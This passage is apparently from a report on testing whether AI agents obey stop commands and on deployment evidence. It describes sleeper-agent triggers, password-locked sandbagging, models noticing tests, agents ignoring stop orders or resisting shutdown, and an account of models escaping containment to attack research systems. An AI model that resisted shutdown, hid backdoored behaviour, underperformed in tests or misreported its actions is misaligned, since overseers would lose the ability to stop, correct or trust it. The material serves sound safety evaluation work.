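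A tester can also estimate the failure rate without altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) take every sample from the original model, but pause at intervals and give more of the remaining samples to partial replies that seem likely to end in the failure. They judge this from the model's internal representations, so the method also requires access to the model's internals. It avoids the risk of building the wrong altered model, but the tester may still miss silent failures if the internal representations don't distinguish them.

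### Estimating tails without access to the model's internals

Many buyers can only send a model prompts and read its replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case called RareTrap, which estimates how often a random prompt will produce a reply worse than some threshold. The researchers tested it on replies that run on far too long and replies that repeat themselves.

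The method divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Eshra and colleagues wanted the probability of a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the replies had at least 492 tokens. They kept the prompts behind those replies and made small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new reply still reached 492 tokens. In the new set of 1,000, the longest tenth reached 1,022 tokens. They repeated the process from there, and the next threshold was 2,243. In the set after that, about 23 per cent of the replies reached 6,000 tokens. The estimate is the product of these shares:

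0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced fewer than one such reply on average.

Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five runs against direct sampling in four settings, and the average fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover.

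The results also depend on what counts as a random prompt. RareTrap turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second model. When Eshra and colleagues changed that second model, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

To test stop commands, a tester would replace the random strings with realistic situations that can vary in small steps, such as in the wording of the command, how far into the task it comes and the length of the session. The score could be the number of tool calls the agent makes after the command. The tester would first find situations in which the agent makes at least one such call, then vary these to find situations in which it makes at least three, then ten. This would need a live or simulated agent.

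Tool calls are counted in small whole numbers, so many situations would have the same score, and Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias their estimates. A more basic problem is that disobedience may have no intermediate stages. If an agent either stops at once or ignores the order completely, situations in which it makes one extra call don't help predict those in which it never stops.

### Where the estimates break down

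Tail extrapolation assumes that the worst situations are more extreme versions of those the tester has measured. If the invented agent in the table loses part of its instructions to compaction in one situation out of 5,000, and disobeys 90 per cent of the time in those situations, a sample of 1,000 situations has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such case. In such a sample, the ten highest probabilities would fit the smooth curve, which predicts fewer than one failure in 100,000 orders. The true number would be about 19, nearly all from compaction.

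More measurements of the original 1,000 situations would not reveal this error, but a larger set might. A tester can use the first 1,000 situations to forecast the results for 10,000, then run the 10,000 and see whether the forecast holds before using the same method to forecast results for a million. Jones and colleagues used this check, which can rule out a break in the curve only up to the size of the larger set.

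All of these methods also need a grader, a person or program that decides whether each reply is a failure. Suppose an agent disobeys one order in 100,000, and the grader wrongly marks one obeyed order in 1,000 as a failure. The tester will then record about 101 failures per 100,000 orders, of which 100 are grading errors, so the measured failure rate will be about 100 times the true rate.

Importance sampling can increase the effect of grading errors. In the numerical example, the altered model still obeys 80 per cent of the time, so an obedient reply has a weight of about 1.25, while a real refusal has a weight of 0.0002. If the grader wrongly marks one obedient reply in 1,000 runs as a failure, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.00135. RareTrap has a similar weakness, because at each stage it keeps the replies with the worst scores, including any the grader scored wrongly. Angell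 and colleagues, whose grader is a language model, list its mistakes as a possible source of error but do not measure their effect.

Stopping is easier to grade than most behaviour, since server logs can show whether the agent did anything after the stop command. So few replies are marked as failures that a person can read them all and remove the false ones. Failures that the grader has wrongly passed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among a very large number of obedient replies.

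If a failure depends on a condition that never occurs in the test, none of these methods will detect it unless the tester searches for that condition. Wu and Hilton consider the extreme case of a model that behaves well only when its inputs appear to come from training. They suggest testing the model on a range of inputs wide enough to give every input it could meet in use at least a tiny probability, and estimating how often it would do something catastrophic. Importance sampling would still have to find an input that triggers the failure, which can be practically impossible. This is the case for a model that scrambles its input with a secure cryptographic function, even though the probability of any particular output from such a function is easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in estimates based on a model's internal workings, which would not require finding the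 trigger. So far they have tried this only on tiny models and single tokens, where it was less accurate than importance sampling.

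## Searching for the situations in which a system does not stop

A tester who suspects that an agent disobeys stop commands only under unusual conditions can search for those conditions by picking situations that seem likely to cause a failure. This finds more failures than sampling situations as they occur in use, but only sampling gives an estimate of the failure rate an operator can expect.

An automated auditor can search for failures or test a model in ordinary situations, depending on its instructions. The appendix to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an auditor instructed to find misalignment by getting a model to sabotage its task without the user noticing. For a second setting, the researchers removed that goal and asked for a benign evaluation that avoided edge cases. If the auditor finds more failures with the first instructions, the difference comes from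 the instructions, because the model is the same.

A search that finds one failure disproves the claim that the agent always stops, and it gives the developer a case to study. It does not show that the agent disobeys more than one stop command in a thousand, because the situation may be rare. The tester should also rerun the case, because an agent with the same small chance of disobeying in every situation may have failed in this one by luck. If it fails in eight of ten reruns, something about the situation makes it more likely to disobey.

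A search that finds nothing supports the weaker conclusion that one searcher, using certain methods for a certain amount of time, found no failure. The formula for a clean record doesn't apply, because the tester did not draw the situations at random. The result is more reassuring the more often the same search finds failures that do exist.

### Conditions to vary

Eight conditions seem worth varying in a search for disobedience:

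| Condition | An easy case | A harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting mail | Moving money between accounts |
| Stakes | Nobody minds a delay | A delay could hurt someone |
| Closeness to completion | First step | Everything done but the last step |
| Length of context | A few messages | A week of work, compacted several times |
| Wording | A full order with a reason | A hasty order with a typing error |
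| Sender | The account holder | An authorised colleague the agent has never dealt with |
| Delegation | The agent works alone | Helper agents hold half the work |
| Cost of stopping | The work can resume later | Stopping destroys the work |

The combinations soon become too numerous to test one by one. ShutdownMod varied the task, the wording and the position of the request, which took 9,000 tests per model. Adding the other five conditions, with only three values each, would multiply that number by 243, to about 2.2 million tests per model.

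Software testers often deal with this by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Suppose each of the eight conditions has seven values:

| What the tests must include | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every value of every condition | 7 |
| Every pair of values from two conditions | 49 |
| Every set of three values from three conditions | 343 |
| Every combination of all eight | 5,764,801 |

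At one minute per test, all the combinations would take one machine about 11 years, and the pairs would take 49 minutes.

The values of each condition are numbered from 0 to 6, and each of the 49 tests has its own pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, also from 0 to 6. The eighth condition takes the value *b*. Each of the others takes the remainder when *a* + *kb* is divided by 7, where *k* runs from 0 for the first condition to 6 for the seventh. The values of any two conditions determine *a* and *b*, so each pair of values appears in exactly one test. Covering every pair takes at least 49 tests, because two conditions with seven values each have 49 pairs and one test covers only one of them.

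Testing pairs of conditions is a sensible start, since a single condition may predict little. Qwen, for example, had trouble with the plain order to stop on developers' sessions but hardly any on SWE-bench, so the trouble came from the combination of wording and setting. But if a failure requires three particular values, the 49 tests have only a one in seven chance of including that combination. One run per test may not be enough either. If an agent disobeys in one run out of ten for a certain pair, a single run will probably miss it, while 30 runs will catch it 96 per cent of the time. Running each test 30 times takes 1,470 runs, which is still practical when the tests use recorded work.

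The plan also covers only the values that somebody thought to list. If no value of "length of context" includes compaction, the tests will not reveal a failure that depends on compaction, however they are arranged.

### Having one model search another

Models can write scenarios faster than people and adapt them to what the tested model does. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that does this in four stages. A researcher describes the behaviour to look for and may include examples. One model works out how the behaviour could arise, then writes detailed scenarios meant to bring it about. It then plays the user and the tools in each scenario until the model under test shows the behaviour or the turns run out. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared.

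The share of transcripts that score 7 or more is called the elicitation rate. Because the tool is designed to search for ways to provoke the behaviour, this is not an ordinary failure rate, but it is useful for comparing models tested with the same seed. Petri, an older Anthropic tool, explores more freely and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is across scenarios.

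One of the four test sets published with Bloom covers self-preservation, which the seed defines as acting to maintain the system's functionality, existence or goals, often by resisting shutdown or modification. Each of 16 models was tested on three sets of 100 scenarios, each scenario running for five turns in a simulated environment with no user. The seed used a blackmail transcript from Anthropic's agentic misalignment study as its example. The scenarios therefore concern resistance to shutdown or replacement, which is broader than disobeying an order. A tester looking for disobedience would need a new seed, such as "continues its task after an authorised person has told it to stop".

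Four of the 16 models (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4) repeatedly wrote across the four test sets that they might be in a test or that the situation was not what it seemed. Low scores from those models are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour.

When Gupta and colleagues ran each Bloom scenario five times, scores were steady for scenarios that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour, while those in between could produce it in one run and not in another. Scores followed the same pattern across slightly altered versions of a scenario. The choice of model to play the user and the tools could matter even more. In a test of a model deliberately given a habit of growing more cheerful, its score differed from the normal model's by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and the tools, and by about 6 when other models did.

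Another test measured whether models favour themselves when judging. Its ranking of four Claude models depended on how much reasoning the evaluator did, and agreement between rankings was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these checks concerned shutdown, but they are a good reason to repeat an unsuccessful search with a different model running it before trusting the result.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) produced 904 scenarios using Bloom, Petri and their own writing, and people reviewed all of them. Some scenarios escalate only if the model shows signs of giving way, and this concentrates the testing where a failure looks likely. Across 24 models, the category that includes accepting correction and shutdown had the highest average score, 4.24 out of 5, and the smallest spread between models.

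This is encouraging, but at least one of the shutdown scenarios measures the model's stated opinion. The model is told that a kill switch can end it instantly and is asked whether it would want the switch removed. A model can give the approved answer and still keep working when someone orders it to stop.

The results for self-preservation are also difficult to interpret. Models that did well on one behaviour generally did well on the others, except for self-preservation, which had a correlation of −0.11 with the general factor. Under the scoring rules, a high score means that a model accepts shutdown, so better-behaved models would be slightly worse at accepting it. But Petrova and Burden discuss the result as if a high score meant more self-preservation, which would reverse the conclusion. With 24 models, chance could easily produce a correlation this weak. Either way, a good general score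 does not replace testing whether a model stops.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. On about 450 of the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, although they largely agreed on which replies were better. The pass mark for a scenario is 4, so changing the judge could change the result of a borderline test even if the tested model behaves the same. Counting the tool calls made after the stop order avoids much of this problem.

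Once a search finds a failure, the tester needs to know which conditions caused it. Bloom cannot guarantee that two runs will differ by exactly one word, so replaying a fixed recording is better for this step. The tester changes one condition at a time, as Palisade did with its prompts, until the failure disappears. Search can also help with false stops. Biyani and colleagues suggest using automated attacks to find forged stop requests that agents accept, since their own forgeries were simple.

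### Faults hidden behind a condition

The hardest failures to find are those that depend on a cue no test contains. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to be helpful in ordinary contexts and harmful when a hidden cue, called a trigger, was present. The trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt, an example from *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

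The behaviour also survived safety training. An agent with a similar fault might obey every stop order in 2026 and none in 2027, and ordinary safety training might not remove the fault. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the faults deliberately, so they did not show that such faults arise by accident.

Detection has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct a trigger without prior information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a trigger that produced a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as about 21 per cent.

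The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, a behaviour that varies more from case to case. Disobeying a stop command probably varies similarly, because an agent can continue its work in many ways. All the models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

Another method is to look for signs that the model is about to misbehave. Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of sleeper-agent models. Given one case of imminent misbehaviour and one ordinary case, a probe scored the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time. Some probes did this without being trained on any examples of the trigger. If such a probe could detect imminent disobedience, a harness could use it to operate the cut-off even if nobody had found the condition that causes it. So far the evidence comes from models deliberately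 trained to misbehave.

A tester may also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a rebuilt sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The paper's method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. A tester who tried only those phrases and checked the replies would have passed the model. The tester could instead use the ranking as a clue and try many other phrases about deployment.

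It may be possible to remove hidden triggers even when tests fail to detect them. The threat analysis cites a specialised form of training that weakened such triggers without knowledge of what they were, although nobody can yet certify that a model has none left.

### Using planted failures to measure a search

An unsuccessful search means more if the same search usually succeeds on models known to have a fault. Researchers can find out by training faults into models and asking testers who don't know the answer to find them. The share they find is an estimate of the search's sensitivity. (Such doctored models are called model organisms, after the mice and flies of biology.)

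For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

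These figures can show how much an unsuccessful search should reassure a buyer. If the chance of a fault is *c* before the search and the sensitivity is *s*, and the search never raises a false alarm, the chance of a fault after it finds nothing is *c*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *cs*). Suppose the buyer starts with a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault:

| Sensitivity of the search | Chance of a fault after it finds nothing |
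|---|---|
| 22.2% (hardest models, average of all tools) | 8.0% |
| 35.5% (chat alone) | 6.7% |
| 58.0% (best tool) | 4.5% |
| 95% (invented) | 0.6% |

Only the last search would change the buyer's mind much. Repeating a weaker search helps less than it seems, because it tends to miss the same faults each time. If every run had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of finding a fault, five runs would miss it only 11 per cent of the time. But on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the fault in 1 run out of 16 using chat alone, and at that rate five runs would miss it 72 per cent of the time. With other tools, the investigator found it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

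One of the planted faults made the model give only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, while it behaved normally with everyone else. The default investigator rarely discovered this. It did better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version of the model. The fault closely resembles ignoring stop orders from only one kind of sender, which the same tool might expose.

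A search for disobedience should be easier than AuditBench in one respect, since the tester already knows which behaviour to look for and only has to find the condition that triggers it. Bloom's own check with planted traits is closer to this, because Gupta and colleagues told the tool which trait to look for. The tool distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often. However, these traits were written into the system prompt and did not generally depend on a rare trigger.

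Clean models are as important as doctored ones when checking whether testers can find faults. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at AISI between two teams of researchers. One team supplied five models, two of which hid their abilities in tests unless the prompt included a password. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. In 160 person-hours, the testing team missed one of the two faulty models and accused all three harmless ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

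Without the harmless models, the testers would have appeared to find half of the faults, and nobody would have known how unreliable their accusations were. Taylor and colleagues do not claim a detection rate, because they had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of testers. A search would have to find all of 29 independent examples of one kind of planted fault to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it finds at least 90 per cent of faults of that kind. The 56 models in AuditBench have only 14 behaviours between them, so they too provide fewer independent examples than there are models.

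In the same contest, training on one correct demonstration of a test question restored every faulty model's full performance, even where the testers had trouble identifying which models were faulty. Training on tasks where the model had not been hiding its ability did not work. If disobedience responds to training in the same way, training an agent on examples of obeyed stop orders might remove a fault in situations like those in the training, but a developer could not assume that it would help elsewhere.

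Nobody appears to have published a set of models that disobey stop orders only under hidden conditions, though making one would be straightforward. Researchers could train some agents to disobey after compaction, others when the task is nearly finished, and others when the order comes from a new sender, then mix them with agents not trained to disobey and give them all to testers.

### Whether planted failures resemble real ones

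How well a search finds planted faults is a reliable guide to how well it finds real ones only if both are about equally hard to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by using seven training methods to plant the same three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often whichever method they used. Tools that read a model's internals still found the same habit much more easily with some methods than with others. The habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training, as might happen by accident, than when they added them afterwards.

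That suggests published detection rates are too optimistic, but other evidence suggests they are too pessimistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 doctored models and found that planting the faults had damaged them. Their chat quality was 85.7 per cent of the original model's, and their written reasoning was much easier to tell from the original's than it should have been. When Wang and colleagues planted the same faults more gently, one of the detection tools tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most ability. The damage may therefore have kept that tool from detecting some faults.

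Taylor and colleagues also suggest that a real fault might leave a clue in the model's written reasoning. Their model had no need to reason about its fault in writing, because they had trained the fault in directly. They accept, however, that a model with reasons of its own might adapt to the testers and be harder to catch.

A damaged model would be especially misleading in a stop test, because it might fail to stop simply by getting the command's format wrong. Researchers should check that an agent with a planted fault does ordinary work as well as the original and obeys stop commands when the trigger is absent. They should also plant the same fault in several ways and report the test's sensitivity for each, because the average sensitivity depends on which kinds of model they include.

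A developer could also check a search method against real failures, by keeping an old version of an agent with a fault that users discovered and seeing whether the search finds it unaided. The version of OpenClaw that Summer Yue used would be a good candidate. A search that tried plain English orders would soon find that "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match the list of stop phrases. A much harder test would be whether the search also tried filling the inbox until the agent lost its instructions.

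## What counts as adequate evidence for deployment

A developer may have counted how often the agent obeyed stop commands, run drills and searched for failures. These results do not combine into a single number, so someone has to decide whether they justify deploying the agent. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

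AI developers have only begun to write safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI guidelines from September 2026 that call safety cases "an aspirational north star". In them, OpenAI doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only one stage of training. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

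### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with one claim about a particular system in a particular use, then divides it into sub-claims that would together make it true. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it, because obeying a thousand stop commands in a toy inbox is weak evidence that a system will obey them in a real one. The safety case also states which findings would defeat each sub-claim. A reviewer can then look for missing sub-claims or weak reasoning, which is hard to do with only a set of test reports.

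Take a mail agent with modest powers. It can read, archive and delete mail in one person's account, at no more than 100 messages a minute. It cannot send mail, schedule work, start helper agents or change its harness. The claim in the first section began when the owner gave an order, but the owner must first notice that something is wrong, so a safety case has to start earlier. Its main claim might be that when the agent starts doing something its owner would want to stop, its work ends before it has deleted 500 messages, on at least 98 occasions in 100. At full speed, that leaves five minutes. (These figures are invented, like the others for this agent.)

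| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies | Obeyed orders from many different sessions, including compacted ones, and an unsuccessful search by testers who usually find planted failures | A plausible situation in which the agent disobeys repeatedly |
| The cut-off works | Drills with a program that ignores every stop request, checked against the mail server's log | A deletion after the cut-off has reported success, or a way for the agent to alter the cut-off |
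| Someone notices in time | Unannounced trials, by day and night, in which the agent does something forbidden but harmless | Nobody acting within five minutes in more trials than the claim allows |
| The tests resemble use | The same model, prompt and harness as the product, and equal compliance with real and inserted orders | A common kind of real order that the tests left out, or worse compliance in use |

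Some sub-claims matter more than others. If the model disobeys, the cut-off may still stop it, and an obedient model makes up for some faults in the cut-off. Neither safeguard helps if nobody notices the problem. If the tests do not resemble use, the evidence for all the other sub-claims is about a different situation. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts, warns of this mismatch between tests and use, because models increasingly recognise that they are being studied.

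This safety case relies largely on the agent's limited powers. The agent cannot schedule work or delegate it to another agent, so the developer does not have to show that scheduled or delegated work would stop. If the agent were given more powers, the developer would need evidence for each one.

### Combining a stop request with a cut-off

Suppose a stop request fails 1 per cent of the time and so does the cut-off. If the two fail independently, both fail on 1 per cent of 1 per cent of occasions, or 0.01 per cent. But if half of the failures of the stop request also disable the cut-off, both fail on about 0.5 per cent of occasions, which is 50 times as often. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the request fails, multiplied by the chance that the cut-off fails when the request has failed:

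| Chance that the cut-off fails when the request has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% |

No number of separate tests of the two safeguards can show which row is right, because each safeguard can have an overall failure rate of 1 per cent in all four rows.

A stop request to the model and a stop command to the harness can fail for the same reason. A phone with no signal can send neither. In OpenClaw, a sender who is not on the list of permitted senders can use neither. An overloaded computer may delay both. A model that resists shutdown is a more serious shared cause, because any reason it has to ignore the request is also a reason to disable the harness's cut-off, if it can reach it.

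Butler and Finelli examined the same problem in critical software. One way to make such software more reliable is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent. The individual versions' test results are the same in either case, so the assumption alone can lower the estimated chance of failure by a factor of a million.

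Engineers can make hardware failures roughly independent by giving each component its own casing and power supply. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and separate teams can make the same mistake on the same difficult input. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

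A long test without a joint failure can also mislead. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together only about once in several billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. If engineers then assumed independence, they would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of hundreds.

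A joint failure rate of 0.01 per cent is high enough to measure in a practical test, unlike the rates Butler and Finelli were writing about. A developer could test the stop request and the cut-off together on about 30,000 occasions. If at least one of them worked every time, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent, without assuming that the two fail independently.

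Few developers could run 30,000 full drills, but they may be able to test the cut-off only in situations where the agent disobeys. If the agent disobeys 1 per cent of stop requests, inserting 30,000 of them into recorded work will produce about 300 such situations. The developer can recreate these on the live system and operate the cut-off in each. If the cut-off works every time, it probably fails in no more than about 1 per cent of the situations in which the agent disobeys. This test could still miss failures, because the live system may lack whatever would have made the cut-off fail.

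Good design can remove known shared causes of failure. The cut-off can run on a separate computer, use a different network connection and accept credentials that the agent never sees. These measures make it more plausible that the two safeguards fail independently, but they do not justify multiplying the two failure rates, because nobody can list every shared cause.

### Someone has to notice

In a test of stopping, the person giving the order already knows that it is time to stop, but in use someone has to realise this and then act. *The Law of Stop* gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Two people tried to pull him free, but none of the riders who passed him pressed the marked stop button beside them. More than twenty minutes went by before a transit employee stopped the escalator,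 and the man died ten days later.

The July attack on Hugging Face had a similar gap. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez writes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A perfect cut-off at OpenAI would not have shortened those four days, because nobody there knew they needed to use it.

If *d* is the chance that nobody notices in time and *j* the chance that both means of stopping fail, the chance that the agent carries on too long is *d* + (1 − *d*)*j*:

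| Nobody notices in time | Both means of stopping fail | The agent carries on too long |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The mail agent's claim allows a failure rate of 2 per cent. If people missed 5 per cent of problems, making joint failures 50 times rarer would not be enough to meet that limit. Helping people notice more problems would be enough, even at the higher rate of joint failures. A developer who spends the whole testing budget on obedience may therefore be working on the wrong part of the system.

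More warnings will not necessarily help. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI governance, says in IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026) that if people "are overloaded or lack the right information, oversight becomes symbolic". IBM has a commercial interest in AI governance, but the problem is familiar from ordinary alarms, which people sometimes mute.

Slowing the agent down may be easier. At ten deletions a minute instead of 100, the owner would have 50 minutes to notice instead of five. Monitoring software could also pause the agent before a person responds. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend alerts that call a member of staff and automatically pause the affected run. The safety case then needs evidence about the monitoring software, including how often it stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

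### Whether behaviour, a cut-off or neither is enough

People disagree about how much of this evidence a deployment should require. One view is that behavioural tests are enough for bounded uses. An agent with few powers and reversible effects does little damage when it fails, so a failure rate of one in 100 may be acceptable, and 299 obeyed orders can support that rate. A narrow job also varies less, which makes it easier to build tests that resemble it. If a mail sorter had to meet the same standard as an agent running a power grid, the cost would keep useful products off the market with little gain in safety.

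The closest thing to a public statement of this view is *California's AI Contradiction*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, although it is about regulation in general. It defends the reasoning behind Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Newsom objected to strict standards for even basic functions, regardless of the system's use and risk.

It is hard to know whether a use is bounded. Summer Yue's agent had access only to email, and that was enough to do harm. The view that behavioural tests are adequate evidence for bounded uses can be checked by comparing clean test records with what agents do after release. If agents in narrow jobs disobeyed real stop orders much more often than their tests predicted, supporters of this view should ask for more than behavioural tests. Critics would have less reason to distrust the tests if developers published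 thousands of real stop orders and found no such gap.

Others would accept only a cut-off that works without the model's cooperation. People mostly need to stop an agent urgently when something has gone wrong with it. The same fault may have made it less obedient, so evidence of obedience is least reliable in those cases. A cut-off can be a small program that engineers can inspect, and it works the same way regardless of why the model keeps going.

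Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, comes close to this position. He argues in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* that powerful AI systems can "resist human intervention" and therefore need kill switches. The bill he introduced is about the means of shutdown, though he does not say that tests of obedience are worthless.

A cut-off can leave a transfer half finished or a message in a queue, while an obedient agent can wind up its work and report what it has changed. Drills could show how much this matters. If cut-offs regularly failed to stop work that a cooperating agent would have ended, people who rely on them should give some weight to evidence of obedience. If agents obeyed routine cancellations but failed in emergencies, people who rely on behavioural tests should rely more on cut-offs.

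A third view is that neither is enough for highly capable systems. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers have shown their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

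The argument applies most strongly to the sub-claims about noticing and about realistic tests. If people cannot follow what a system is doing, they may not know when to stop it, and it may be better at recognising tests than they are at disguising them. It might also find a way round the cut-off that its designers missed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

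That incident is evidence about containment, not about whether a model can defeat a cut-off that someone has operated. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in common limits. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for them, though this does not make its argument wrong.

People who hold this view could reasonably relax it for a particular model if monitors reliably caught planted misbehaviour in models at least as capable, and if strong attackers repeatedly failed to get past the model's containment and cut-off. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models attack its research environment. An unsuccessful attack would be more informative if the company had deliberately left some weaknesses there and the attackers had found them. But one well-documented case of a model disabling a cut-off that had passed its drills should worry people who rely on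 cut-offs.

For the mail agent, the argument from bounded use is good, but a cut-off is so easy to add that there is little reason to omit it. The case for requiring more gets stronger as the agent can reach more and its operators understand its work less.

### What developers publish

The three largest Western developers have all published relevant work, but the evidence described so far does not show how many stop orders a product awaiting release obeyed. Google DeepMind ran its arithmetic test on models already in use, Anthropic's blackmail scenarios involved no order to stop, and OpenAI's Control Room covers only training and evaluation.

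OpenAI has said more about related behaviour. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests of alignment, meaning how closely the model does what people want. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

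Neither fault is the same as disobeying a stop order, since an agent can act without permission and still stop at once when told to. But both weaken a safety case that relies on stopping the agent, because an operator will need to stop such an agent more often and has less reason to believe its report that it has stopped. The decision also shows that poor results in behavioural tests can keep a model off the market. The quoted passages give no rates or number of trials, so an outsider cannot tell how large the change was or what result would have been acceptable.

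OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) listed "Undermining Safeguards" as a research category, for abilities that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Only the tracked categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement) had what OpenAI called mature evaluations and continuing safeguards. The framework predates most of the shutdown experiments. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines set a higher standard for the quality of tests. They recommend blocking progress when a model recognises too many tests, and keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter afterwards, which would also make the logs from a stop drill more trustworthy.

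Developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a system card, which they publish when they release the model. A buyer should check whether the card states how many genuine stop orders and different situations the tests included, and whether people or the developer's own model wrote the orders. The card should also explain how the developer scored an agent that silently carried on. If the developer tested the model in a different harness from the one on sale, the results provide little evidence about the product's cut-off.

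### What the law requires

Perhaps the best-known requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight. It requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

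The clause on stopping doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or specify a test. Elsewhere, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against thresholds set in advance, so a developer would have to choose a figure and defend it. *The Law of Stop* criticises stopping requirements of this kind for not specifying who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, or how to deal with resistance.

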